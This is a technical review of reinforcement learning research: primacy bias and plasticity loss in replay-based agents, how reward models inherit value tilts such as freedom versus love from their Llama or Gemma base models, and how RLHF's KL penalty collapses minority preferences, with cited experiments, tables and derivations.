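This overestimation differs from deliberate optimism, a common technique that raises the value of actions the agent has seldom tried. Q-learning can overestimate actions it has tried many thousands of times, as it did in roulette.

Because the best bias depends on the task, Lan and colleagues made it adjustable. Their algorithm keeps several estimates of each action's value, finds the lowest one for each action, and picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest. For eight equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, their formula gives a bias, before discounting, of +0.78 with one estimate per action, +0.13 with three and −0.06 with four. A developer cannot use the formula to determine which bias suits a new task, and Lan and colleagues chose the number of estimates for each of their test games by trial.

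## Agents that rely too much on their early experience

Deep Q-learning agents usually train on each experience many times. After every step, the agent saves the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, and each update uses a random batch from this buffer. Reusing experience reduces the amount of interaction an agent needs, but the agent reuses its earliest experience most. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argued that agents overfit this early experience and then learn badly from later experience. They called this primacy bias, after the human tendency to give first impressions too much weight.

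### How often an agent reuses each experience

Suppose an agent adds one experience per step, never deletes any, and makes $B$ random draws from the buffer at each step. When the buffer holds $i$ experiences, each draw has a chance of $1/i$ of picking any particular one. Over $N$ steps, the expected number of draws of experience number $t$ is therefore

$$B\left(\frac{1}{t} + \frac{1}{t+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right),$$

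which is close to $B\ln(N/t)$ unless $t$ is very small. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, derive this count. With one update per step, a batch of 256 and a million steps, it gives the following numbers:

| Experience | Expected draws |
|---|---|
| 1st | 3,685 |
| 1,001st | 1,768 |
| 100,001st | 589 |
| 500,001st | 177 |
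| 900,001st | 27 |

At any moment, old and new experiences in the buffer are equally likely to enter the next batch. Early experiences are sampled more often in total because they have been in the buffer longer and it held few others at first. Raising the replay ratio, the number of updates per step, multiplies the number of times each experience is sampled by the same factor. But a high ratio also makes the agent train heavily while the buffer is still very small. At 32 updates per step, an agent has made 32,000 updates by the time it has 1,000 experiences.

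### Overtraining an agent on its first steps

Nikishin and colleagues tested an extreme case with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains a policy together with a network that estimates the value of actions. They trained two agents to make a simulated four-legged robot run, a task from the DeepMind Control Suite. One agent trained normally, with one update per step. The other collected 100 experiences, made 100,000 updates on them, and then continued normally. The second agent had not recovered after almost a million further steps. Penalizing large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, did not help at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

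Both agents had the same task and algorithm, so the extra updates caused the failure. They may have caused it partly through the data, since an agent that acts badly also collects poorer experience.

Nikishin and colleagues tested that possibility in a second experiment. They trained SAC on the same task with nine updates per step, which made it perform poorly. They then gave its buffer to a new agent with the same algorithm and settings but fresh random weights. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected useful experience, but the weights it had learned kept it from improving.

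This result rules out the simplest data explanation, that the failing agent's experience contained nothing worth learning from. It doesn't show that the buffer alone was enough, because the new agent also kept acting and could correct its mistakes with its own experience. That further experience may matter a great deal. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) describes an experiment by Ostrovski and colleagues in which a passive agent failed to learn a task from exactly the data an active agent was learning it from, even though both had the same architecture and loss.

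The new agent also had a large, varied buffer from its first update, whereas the failing agent had started with almost no data. The difference could therefore come from the order in which experience arrived. The test does not show what was wrong with the old weights either. They may have overfit, but any other damage to the network would give the same result.

### Periodic resets

Nikishin and colleagues propose to fix the problem by giving some layers of the network new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. They tested this on three algorithms. SPR plays Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that allows only 100,000 steps of play, and they reset the last of its five layers every 20,000 steps. For SAC, they reset all the networks every 200,000 steps. For DrQ, which controls simulated robots from camera images, they reset the last three of seven layers, also every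 200,000 steps.

The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results to limit the effect of outliers. On Atari, a score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches human performance. On the Control Suite, the maximum is 1,000. Each score comes from the best training settings found for that version.

| Algorithm and benchmark | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
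| SPR, Atari 100k | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, Control Suite | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, Control Suite | 569 | 762 |

SPR's ordinary mean rose much more, from 0.578 to 0.911, but over half of that increase came from one game, Up N Down. Resets raised the score in 18 games and lowered it in eight.

The benefit depends strongly on the replay ratio, as these interquartile means for SAC show:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
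|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets seem to do more harm than good, although the confidence intervals overlap. With more updates per step, they prevent most of the decline. This pattern fits the idea that agents overfit to the small amount of experience they collect early on. Resets also helped SPR more when its training targets were noisier, which fits the same explanation.

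Emptying the replay buffer when resetting the weights forced DrQ to learn almost from scratch, so the method depends on the stored experience. Restoring the original starting weights worked as well as drawing new ones, so the original weights were not simply unlucky. A reset temporarily lowers performance, which could be a problem for an agent already in use. It also removes every fault stored in the affected weights, so its success is little evidence of which fault was there.

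### The rival explanation: plasticity loss

Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) report in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that recent research has shifted from early overfitting to measurable faults inside a network. Plasticity is a network's ability to learn new targets. One way to measure plasticity loss is to train a used network and a freshly initialized one on the same new task with the same optimizer. If the used network ends with a loss of 0.30 and the fresh one with 0.10, the plasticity loss is 0.20. The fresh-agent experiment is similar to this measurement, so it is evidence of plasticity loss whatever the cause.

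The survey discusses three main faults:

- **Dead or dormant units.** A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input. If its input is negative for all the training data, its gradient is zero as well, and training can't revive it. A common measure divides a unit's average activity by the average for its layer and calls the unit dormant if the result falls below a small threshold.
- **Growing weights.** Large weights can make the loss change more abruptly, so that an update of the usual size overshoots. They can also push units into ranges where their output hardly varies.
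- **Collapsing features.** The last hidden layer may come to represent different states by nearly the same numbers. The output layer then has difficulty giving those states different values.

In this account, the underlying problem is that the targets the network has to fit keep changing, because the agent's policy and value estimates change throughout training. Klein and colleagues think that high replay ratios worsen plasticity loss but are unlikely to be its main cause, because the loss also occurs in an ordinary Double DQN agent on games such as Phoenix and Space Invaders.

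### Evidence that separates the explanations

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) repeated the overtraining experiment on a task in which a robot finger spins an object. The researchers collected 1,000 experiences and trained on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. The estimated action values grew to extreme levels even for the collected experiences, which an overfitted network would have estimated correctly. The agents eventually learned, but more slowly the longer the initial training had lasted.

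Hussing and colleagues trace the problem to overestimated values for actions missing from the buffer, which the optimizer's momentum then amplifies. They fix this by dividing the output vector of the value network's last hidden layer by its length, which keeps the outputs from growing without limit. With this change, an agent that had made 100,000 early updates started learning immediately. On the wider benchmark, an agent with this change did about as well using eight updates per step as an ordinary agent with resets did using 32.

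They also found such runaway values in ordinary training at 32 updates per step. These could begin at any time, which is hard to explain by early experience alone. But resets further improved their repaired agent at 32 updates per step, so runaway values can't be the only problem. Nikishin and colleagues had used a different task and a tenth as many initial experiences, which may be why their agent never recovered.

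Kang and colleagues defend the original explanation. They trained SAC with ten updates per step and seven resets, and found that its errors on recent experience still rose as training went on. They infer that resets do not change the imbalance in the buffer. Their count, however, includes draws used to train weights that a later reset erased. If a reset replaces the whole network after 800,000 of the million steps in the earlier example, the new weights train on each of the 800,000 older experiences about 57 times, so the earliest no longer have an advantage over the rest of that group.

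Kang and colleagues' own fix makes an experience less likely to be selected as it ages, down to a tenth of the chance of a new one. Combined with a network that gains layers during training, it raised final scores by 53% and 27% on two tasks, compared with resets alone. They also compared ways of sampling the buffer in their full algorithm. Favouring recent experience worked best, and favouring experiences with large errors also helped. CUER, which evens out how often each experience is drawn over the whole run, made little or no difference. If unequal reuse were the main cause of over-reliance on early experience, CUER should have helped. Recent experience may be useful because it resembles what the agent will do next. Each comparison used only four tasks and three runs, so this is weak evidence against the replay explanation.

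Agents without a replay buffer also develop some of the faults, including dormant units. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains on new experience for a few updates and then discards it. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), the share of dormant units in PPO agents with ReLU networks still rose over a series of changing tasks.

These symptoms do not reliably measure plasticity, though. In the same study, networks trained by a genetic algorithm developed larger weights without losing plasticity, and their share of dormant units was no higher than in untrained networks. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that plasticity does not consistently fall as weights grow. *AltNet* (2025) concludes that the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown. There is strong evidence that training can damage a network's ability to learn later, but much weaker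 evidence that overfitting to early experience is the usual reason.

### Language models

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly doesn't use a growing buffer of past responses. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the usual methods sample new responses from the current model, use them for a few updates and throw them away. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) explain that stored responses quickly become outdated as the model changes, so their buffer removes responses once they reach a certain age.

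Even so, early successes can have a lasting influence. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that training with verifiable rewards disproportionately reinforces the problems a model can solve at the start, and can make it worse at others. The model trains on its own samples, and at first it produces correct answers to reinforce only on those problems.

Earlier reinforcement learning can also make a new task much harder to learn. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and then on a fact-checking task. Its accuracy on the second task fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400 steps, while the base model learned the task. A model first trained on physics reached 19.9%, so the damage depends on the first task. Once nearly every sampled answer is wrong, nearly all the answers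 receive the same reward, and the update has almost nothing to reinforce. The collapse therefore doesn't prove that the network can no longer fit new targets.

*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer parallel to overtraining on early data. The researchers fine-tuned a model on worked math solutions for either 2 or 32 passes before reinforcement learning. The longer training cut the loss on those solutions from 0.111 to 0.002 and made the model extremely confident in each next token. This model started reinforcement learning with slightly higher accuracy than the one trained for 2 passes, 15.8% against 15.2%, but improved much less. Averaging its weights with the base model's and restoring selected neurons to their original values recovered the gains. Both explanations fit, since the model had nearly memorized its examples and its weights had also moved unusually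 far.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run in which scores on programming problems dropped sharply when the developers extended training. Without changing the model's weights, they replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's running averages, and training became productive again. Permanently damaged weights would have prevented this recovery. The developers made both changes at once, so either could have been responsible.

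*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why a new reference model helps that doesn't depend on overfitting or lost plasticity. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of giving the best answer (reward 1), a 70% chance of giving a good one (reward 0.9) and a 20% chance of giving a useless one (reward 0). Policy-gradient training changes each answer's score in proportion to its probability, so the good answer's score rises faster than the best answer's. After one exact update with a step size of 1, the good answer's probability rises to 74.1% and the best answer's falls to 9.7%, even though the average reward increases from 0.73 to 0.76.

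Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases this decline continues until the policy almost never produces the best answer, and progress stalls for an exponentially long time. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a large improvement also allows the decline. Regularly updating the reference model allows a stronger penalty, which keeps the changes in each round small but still lets the policy change a lot over many rounds. The proof of the stall uses a constructed problem with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each answer. It shows that training can stall without a faulty network or a misleading sample of early experience, but not how often this happens in large language models.

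## Reward models that keep the values of the model they were built from

Developers almost always build a reward model by taking a finished language model and training it on human comparisons. Some of the language model's values can survive that training, much as damaged weights persisted in the overtrained agents.

### From language model to reward model

A language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. Its output layer then turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace the output layer with a "reward head", which turns the hidden state at the end of a response into a single score:

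$$r(x,y) = w\cdot h(x,y).$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state after prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $w$ is the list of weights in the head. The head is new, but the layers that compute $h$ keep the language model's weights. That language model, called the reward model's base model, is often one that developers have already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

Training then fits the scores to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. As with the logistic loss in classification, a pair barely changes the weights once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. For responses unlike any in the comparisons, the scores depend heavily on what the hidden state already represented. Many reward models can fit the same comparisons, and the starting weights help determine which one training finds.

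Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that the weights a reward model starts from matter even when the pretraining corpus is the same. They pretrained the language model T5 five times, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and which text was sampled from the corpus. They then made five reward models from each version. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the smallest models, accuracy on a summarization task averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often. These differences are random, but base models from different companies could produce consistent ones.

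### Scoring one-word answers

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced exhaustive token search to look for such differences. They gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for the four models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for the six built on Meta's Llama 3 family. The search needs no random sampling and is certain to find the highest-scoring single-token answer.

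Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". Across the ten models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), measured the difference with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The lists contain words of agency, which concern individual goals (such as "success", "ability" and "freedom"), and words of communion, which concern relationships (such as "love", "family" and "friendship"). The same ten reward models scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts, half of which asked for the best thing and half for the worst. Only some of the later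 analyses searched the whole vocabulary.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The models were therefore responding to the meaning of the question rather than giving some words higher scores whatever the prompt.

The effect sizes, measured as Cohen's $d$, were between 0.40 and 0.43. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If both groups follow a normal distribution, a $d$ of 0.4 means that a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time. The two families overlap a good deal, but the difference is clearer among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most when a policy is trained on the reward. On average,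 the top ten tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models. Llama-based models thus favour agency only in comparison with Gemma-based ones.

A second dictionary, with 2,040 words covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words of authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words of care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both kinds of prompt, which suggests a bias toward certain words more than a difference in values.

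These ten models alone are not enough to show that the base model is responsible, because they come from several developers and differ in their training data. The Gemma-based models also tend to be larger than the Llama-based ones. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, and no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion.

### The same difference in the language models

If the reward models inherited the difference, the language models they came from should show it too. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal when the prompt asks for the worst thing. The pretrained-only versions did too, so instruction tuning can't be the only source.

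They also compared the language models across all the tokens that both can produce. The formula for the optimal policy in RLHF can be rearranged to give the reward that would turn one model, $\pi_1$, into another, $\pi_2$:

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. In practice, this implicit reward exaggerates differences between answers that neither model would give. If one model gives a token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the other $10^{-9}$, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. For a token whose probability rises from 1% to 90%, it is only 4.5. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the first figure to almost nothing and the second to about 2.

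They tested this measure on a version of Gemma that they had fine-tuned to answer with ten words of authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". All ten words received the highest scores. They then applied the measure to the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, using the original "greatest thing ever" prompt. Of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned models from the two families. These models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size. Size differences between the reward models are therefore unlikely to explain the original result.

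### Training on identical comparisons

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same comparisons, loss and settings for both. They trained one pair of reward models on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from the separate Unified Feedback collection. Every run made two passes through its data. The researchers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and used it to score the whole vocabulary.

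In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the start. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model did the opposite, raising its scores for "families" and "compromises" and lowering them for "accuracy" and "decision". Training on the comparisons was therefore bringing the two models closer together. But about a third of the way through training, the rankings of both kinds of words levelled off, and the gap remained until the end.

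The source of the comparisons made little difference to the final gap, while the amount did:

| Base models | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Gap narrowed early, then stayed open |
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Gap shrank with more data; about 100,000 needed to mitigate it |
| Qwen against Llama or Gemma | Up to 106,000 | Gap did not close |
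| Llama and Gemma, trained by Yang and colleagues | More than 630,000 | Large gap remained |

The Qwen-based models, built on a small model from Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. Their gap did not narrow during training on Skywork and may have widened. An amount of data that narrows the gap between one pair of base models may not narrow it for another.

Yang and colleagues used a different method, so the last row is not a controlled test of the amount of data. Their method keeps the original output layer alongside the reward head and penalizes changes that would damage the model's ability to generate text. That penalty may also preserve the base model's values.

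The figure of 100,000 is uncertain too. In the Skywork runs, the gap stopped shrinking after roughly 50,000 comparisons, so it isn't obvious why a larger set should help. There was one pair of runs for each amount of data, so chance may have affected the apparent threshold. The researchers also trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Training all the weights might remove more of the inherited difference, or might need less data to remove it.

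### Where the difference comes from

The controlled runs used identical comparisons, so the comparisons cannot explain why the two reward models differ. The gap is a fine-tuning bias in the sense that it depends on which model the developer chose to start from. It may still be a data bias from an earlier stage. Llama and Gemma learned from different text, which their makers have not published, and one set may have contained more praise of freedom. The two models also differ in architecture, vocabulary and instruction tuning, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

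*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* comes closer to separating the effects of the training stages. It studied cognitive biases in OLMo-7B and T5-11B by fine-tuning each model once on its own instruction data and once on the other's. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. This suggests the biases originate in pretraining, but the two models differ in design as well as pretraining text.

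Fine-tuning also affects what a reward model inherits. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B, which share the same pretraining but had different fine-tuning. The reward models had different strengths, and skills from the fine-tuning seemed to carry over. Fine-tuning can change a model's values too. *where do llm values come from*, a project from the MATS research programme, ranked 265 values in successive versions of OLMo 3 7B. The ranking changed most during supervised fine-tuning on instructions and direct preference optimization, and little during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers often build reward models from instruction-tuned models, so what these reward models inherit probably comes from fine-tuning as well as pretraining.

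Comparing reward models from different model families also provides no neutral reference point. If two of them disagree, at most one can match the annotators' values exactly, but the difference doesn't show which is closer or how the annotators would weigh freedom against love.

### How much a single word reveals

Preference data mostly consist of full responses to ordinary requests, so a one-word answer about the greatest thing ever is an unusual input. Inherited differences should be largest on such inputs, because the preference data constrain their scores least. The gap could be much smaller for the responses that a reward model normally scores. The 54 prompts do little to rule this out, since they are rewordings of two questions.

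The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues also examined answers several tokens long. It found high- and low-scoring ones using an optimization method borrowed from research on jailbreaking, which searches for text that gets past a model's safeguards. These answers showed the same broad patterns as the one-token answers, but they are still very different from a normal paragraph of advice.

Reward models can differ in how they score particular words and still match the opinions of the same demographic groups best. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to opinion questions, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The closeness of the match depended mainly on the reward model. On one data set, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is perfect. But the order of the groups, from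 best matched to worst, was largely similar across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, and it reached 0.91 for income groups, though it was only 0.05 for citizenship. Because the study was not a controlled comparison of base models, it does not contradict the one-word result, but it does limit how far that result can be generalized.

### From the reward to the policy

If the policy and the reward model come from the same base model, the base model's values can influence the policy twice, through the reference model and through the reward. Suppose the reference model is twice as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love", and the reward model scores "Freedom" 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.05$, the reward multiplies the odds of "Freedom" over "Love" by $e^2$, so the optimal policy answers "Freedom" about 15 times as often. If the reward model instead scores "Love" 0.1 higher,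 the optimal policy answers "Love" nearly four times as often as "Freedom". A stronger KL penalty would weaken the influence of the reward, but it would also keep the policy closer to the reference model's values.

Developers have a practical reason to take the policy and the reward model from the same family. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a Tulu 3 policy that started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests of ability. Decent reward models from the same lineage raised the score to around 60, while those that started from a different model often gave little or no improvement, even when they did very well on benchmarks. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that part of the advantage may come from reward models favouring the style of familiar models. Pairing models from the same lineage works best for performance, but it is also most likely to reinforce any bias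 in values that the two models share.

Christian and colleagues did not train policies on their reward models, so they inferred the effect on finished systems from the top-scoring tokens. Eisenstein and colleagues did train policies, and found that each became closely tuned to the reward model it was trained on. Disagreement between reward models also grew during training, especially with a weak KL penalty. These results show that a reward model's peculiarities can reach a policy, but not that a preference for agency or communion does.

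Another experiment isolates the effect of the model the policy starts from. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on two sets of feedback, using either direct preference optimization or PPO. They asked the models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight the answers gave to being informative and to being kind. Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did under both methods and with both sets of feedback. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the two models did not converge.

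All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so this persistent difference came from the policies, not the reward. But on one measure, how informative a speaker wants to appear, PPO brought all the policies to about the same value, while direct preference optimization left Qwen and Llama apart. The shared reward might have caused the PPO policies to converge. Testing that would require repeating the runs with a reward model built on another model family.

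### Possible remedies

More comparisons are the simplest remedy, but the Qwen results show that they may not be enough, and the training method may matter as well. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in policies. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B to give the typical Democratic or Republican answer to survey questions in different proportions, then tried to restore an even balance. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data worked for every copy. Direct preference optimization on balanced data changed the copies little, and the most extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced. Direct preference optimization uses the same kind of comparison loss as a reward model, so this result makes it more plausible that training on comparisons is a weak way to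 remove values a model already has, although the experiment did not involve reward models.

Another option is to combine several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of five worked better than single models, and that groups worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs rather than the same one. The models' scores need a common zero point before they can be combined, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. The researchers therefore added a small penalty that kept the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. Combining models did not remove errors that all five shared. Mixing Llama- and Gemma-based models could average out their opposite tilts, but nobody has shown that the average would be closer to what people want.

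*BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the reward head and leaves the inherited layers unchanged. It learns which attributes of a response affect the score, then reduces the head's dependence on the unwanted ones. Averaged across five reward models, one version raised results on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The targets were superficial attributes such as length and confidence. Applying the method to agency and communion would be harder, because a developer would first have to decide how much weight each should have.

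## Minority preferences that vanish even when the reward model is accurate

Standard RLHF can produce a policy that doesn't match people's preferences even when the reward model represents them exactly. For example, if 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, the policy can end up almost never giving answer B. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They trace it to the objective that the policy is trained to maximize, so a more accurate reward model would not prevent it.

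### From 70/30 to 99.98/0.02

In the Bradley–Terry model, a 70/30 split means that $e^{r_A - r_B} = 7/3$, so A scores about 0.85 higher than B. Xiao and colleagues call a policy *preference matching* if it gives answers in the proportions that the scores imply:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

With only A and B to choose from, such a policy answers A 70% of the time. The optimal policy under RLHF instead multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. For these two answers, its odds are

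$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference model gives both answers equally often and $\beta = 1$, the odds of A are 7 to 3 and the policy matches the population. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $(7/3)^{10}$, about 4,784 to 1, so A gets 99.98%. If $\beta$ is 1 but the reference model gives A only 20% of the time, the odds are 0.25 × 7/3 = 0.583, and A gets 0.583/1.583, or about 37%, even though the majority prefers it.

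| $\beta$ | Share of A, reference model at 50/50 | Share of A, reference model at 20/80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 21% |
| 1 | 70% | 37% |
| 0.38 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.92% |

In the last column, a $\beta$ of 0.38 gives the correct 70% only because two errors cancel. A prompt with a different split would need a different $\beta$, but developers normally use one value for all prompts.

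*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that that value is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% for the majority. Direct preference optimization has the same optimum, so it has the same problem. Removing the penalty is worse. The average reward is then highest when the policy always gives the top-scoring answer, so even a 51/49 split becomes 100/0. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) described this collapse under pure reward maximization.

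The reference model's skew can also be extreme. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model often gave one response a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length are responsible. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of one half, a response ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less likely.

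### A penalty that matches preferences

To find a penalty without this bias, Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL term with an unknown function $R$ of each response's probability. The policy then maximizes $\sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i + R(\pi_i))$, where the probabilities $\pi_i$ add up to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total, so this quantity must be the same for every response:

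$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = \text{constant}.$$

In a preference-matching policy, $r_i$ equals $\log \pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives $R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log\pi + \text{constant}$. The left side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$, so integrating both sides and dividing by $\pi$ gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The two constants have no effect on the best policy. $C_1$ adds the same amount to every policy's total, and so does the last term, because each response contributes $\pi_i \times C_2/\pi_i = C_2$. That leaves $-\log\pi$, whose average over the policy's responses is the Shannon entropy. Entropy is highest when all responses are equally likely, so the penalty is a bonus for variety.

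In the 70/30 example, let A's reward be 0.85 and B's be 0. A policy that always answers A earns 0.85 in reward and no entropy bonus. An even split earns 0.42 in reward and 0.69 in entropy, for a total of 1.12. The 70/30 policy earns 0.59 in reward and 0.61 in entropy, for a total of 1.20, which is the highest possible.

The KL penalty corresponds to $R = -\beta\log\pi + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This has the required form only if $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives every response the same probability, which no language model does. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing KL with another divergence of the same general family does not remove the reference model's skew. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the policy is still moving towards the wrong target. The proof, like the formula for the RLHF optimum, assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution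 over responses and that training finds the best one.

### Tests on two language models

When used directly, the new objective made the models produce gibberish, including one response that repeated the word "thank" over and over. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is per token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Meaningless strings of tokens vastly outnumber real sentences, and the entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over them. The reward model cannot reliably penalize these strings, because it was trained on comparisons of real text.

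Xiao and colleagues therefore used a conditional version, which applies the entropy bonus only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold and applies a KL penalty elsewhere. To test it, they generated two responses to each test prompt and measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative preference for them and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match.

| Model | $\beta$ | Standard RLHF | Conditional version, best threshold |
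|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

In the main results, the score fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT (41%). The match is still poor. A policy that always chose a response with only a 21% share under the reward model would also score 1.57. We can also learn little from these tests about the collapse caused by a small $\beta$, because the researchers divided the rewards by $\beta$ and treated the result as the preferences to match. They mainly measured the skew from the reference model.

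The conditional version also had side effects. For Llama at $\beta = 1$, the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method is supposed to reward entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the policy may concentrate on responses above the threshold. They also concede that using the reference model to decide which text is natural is somewhat arbitrary. This choice could especially harm minority views, since a view the reference model rarely expresses is more likely to fall below the threshold and stay subject to the KL penalty.

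The method can also misrepresent people's opinions, because it matches preferences between texts and one opinion can be worded in several ways. Suppose there is one way to word answer A and three ways to word answer B, and 70% of people prefer A to each wording of B. The matching policy gives A a weight of 7 and each wording of B a weight of 3. A then gets 7/16 of the probability, or 44%, and the minority opinion gets the other 56% because it has more wordings.

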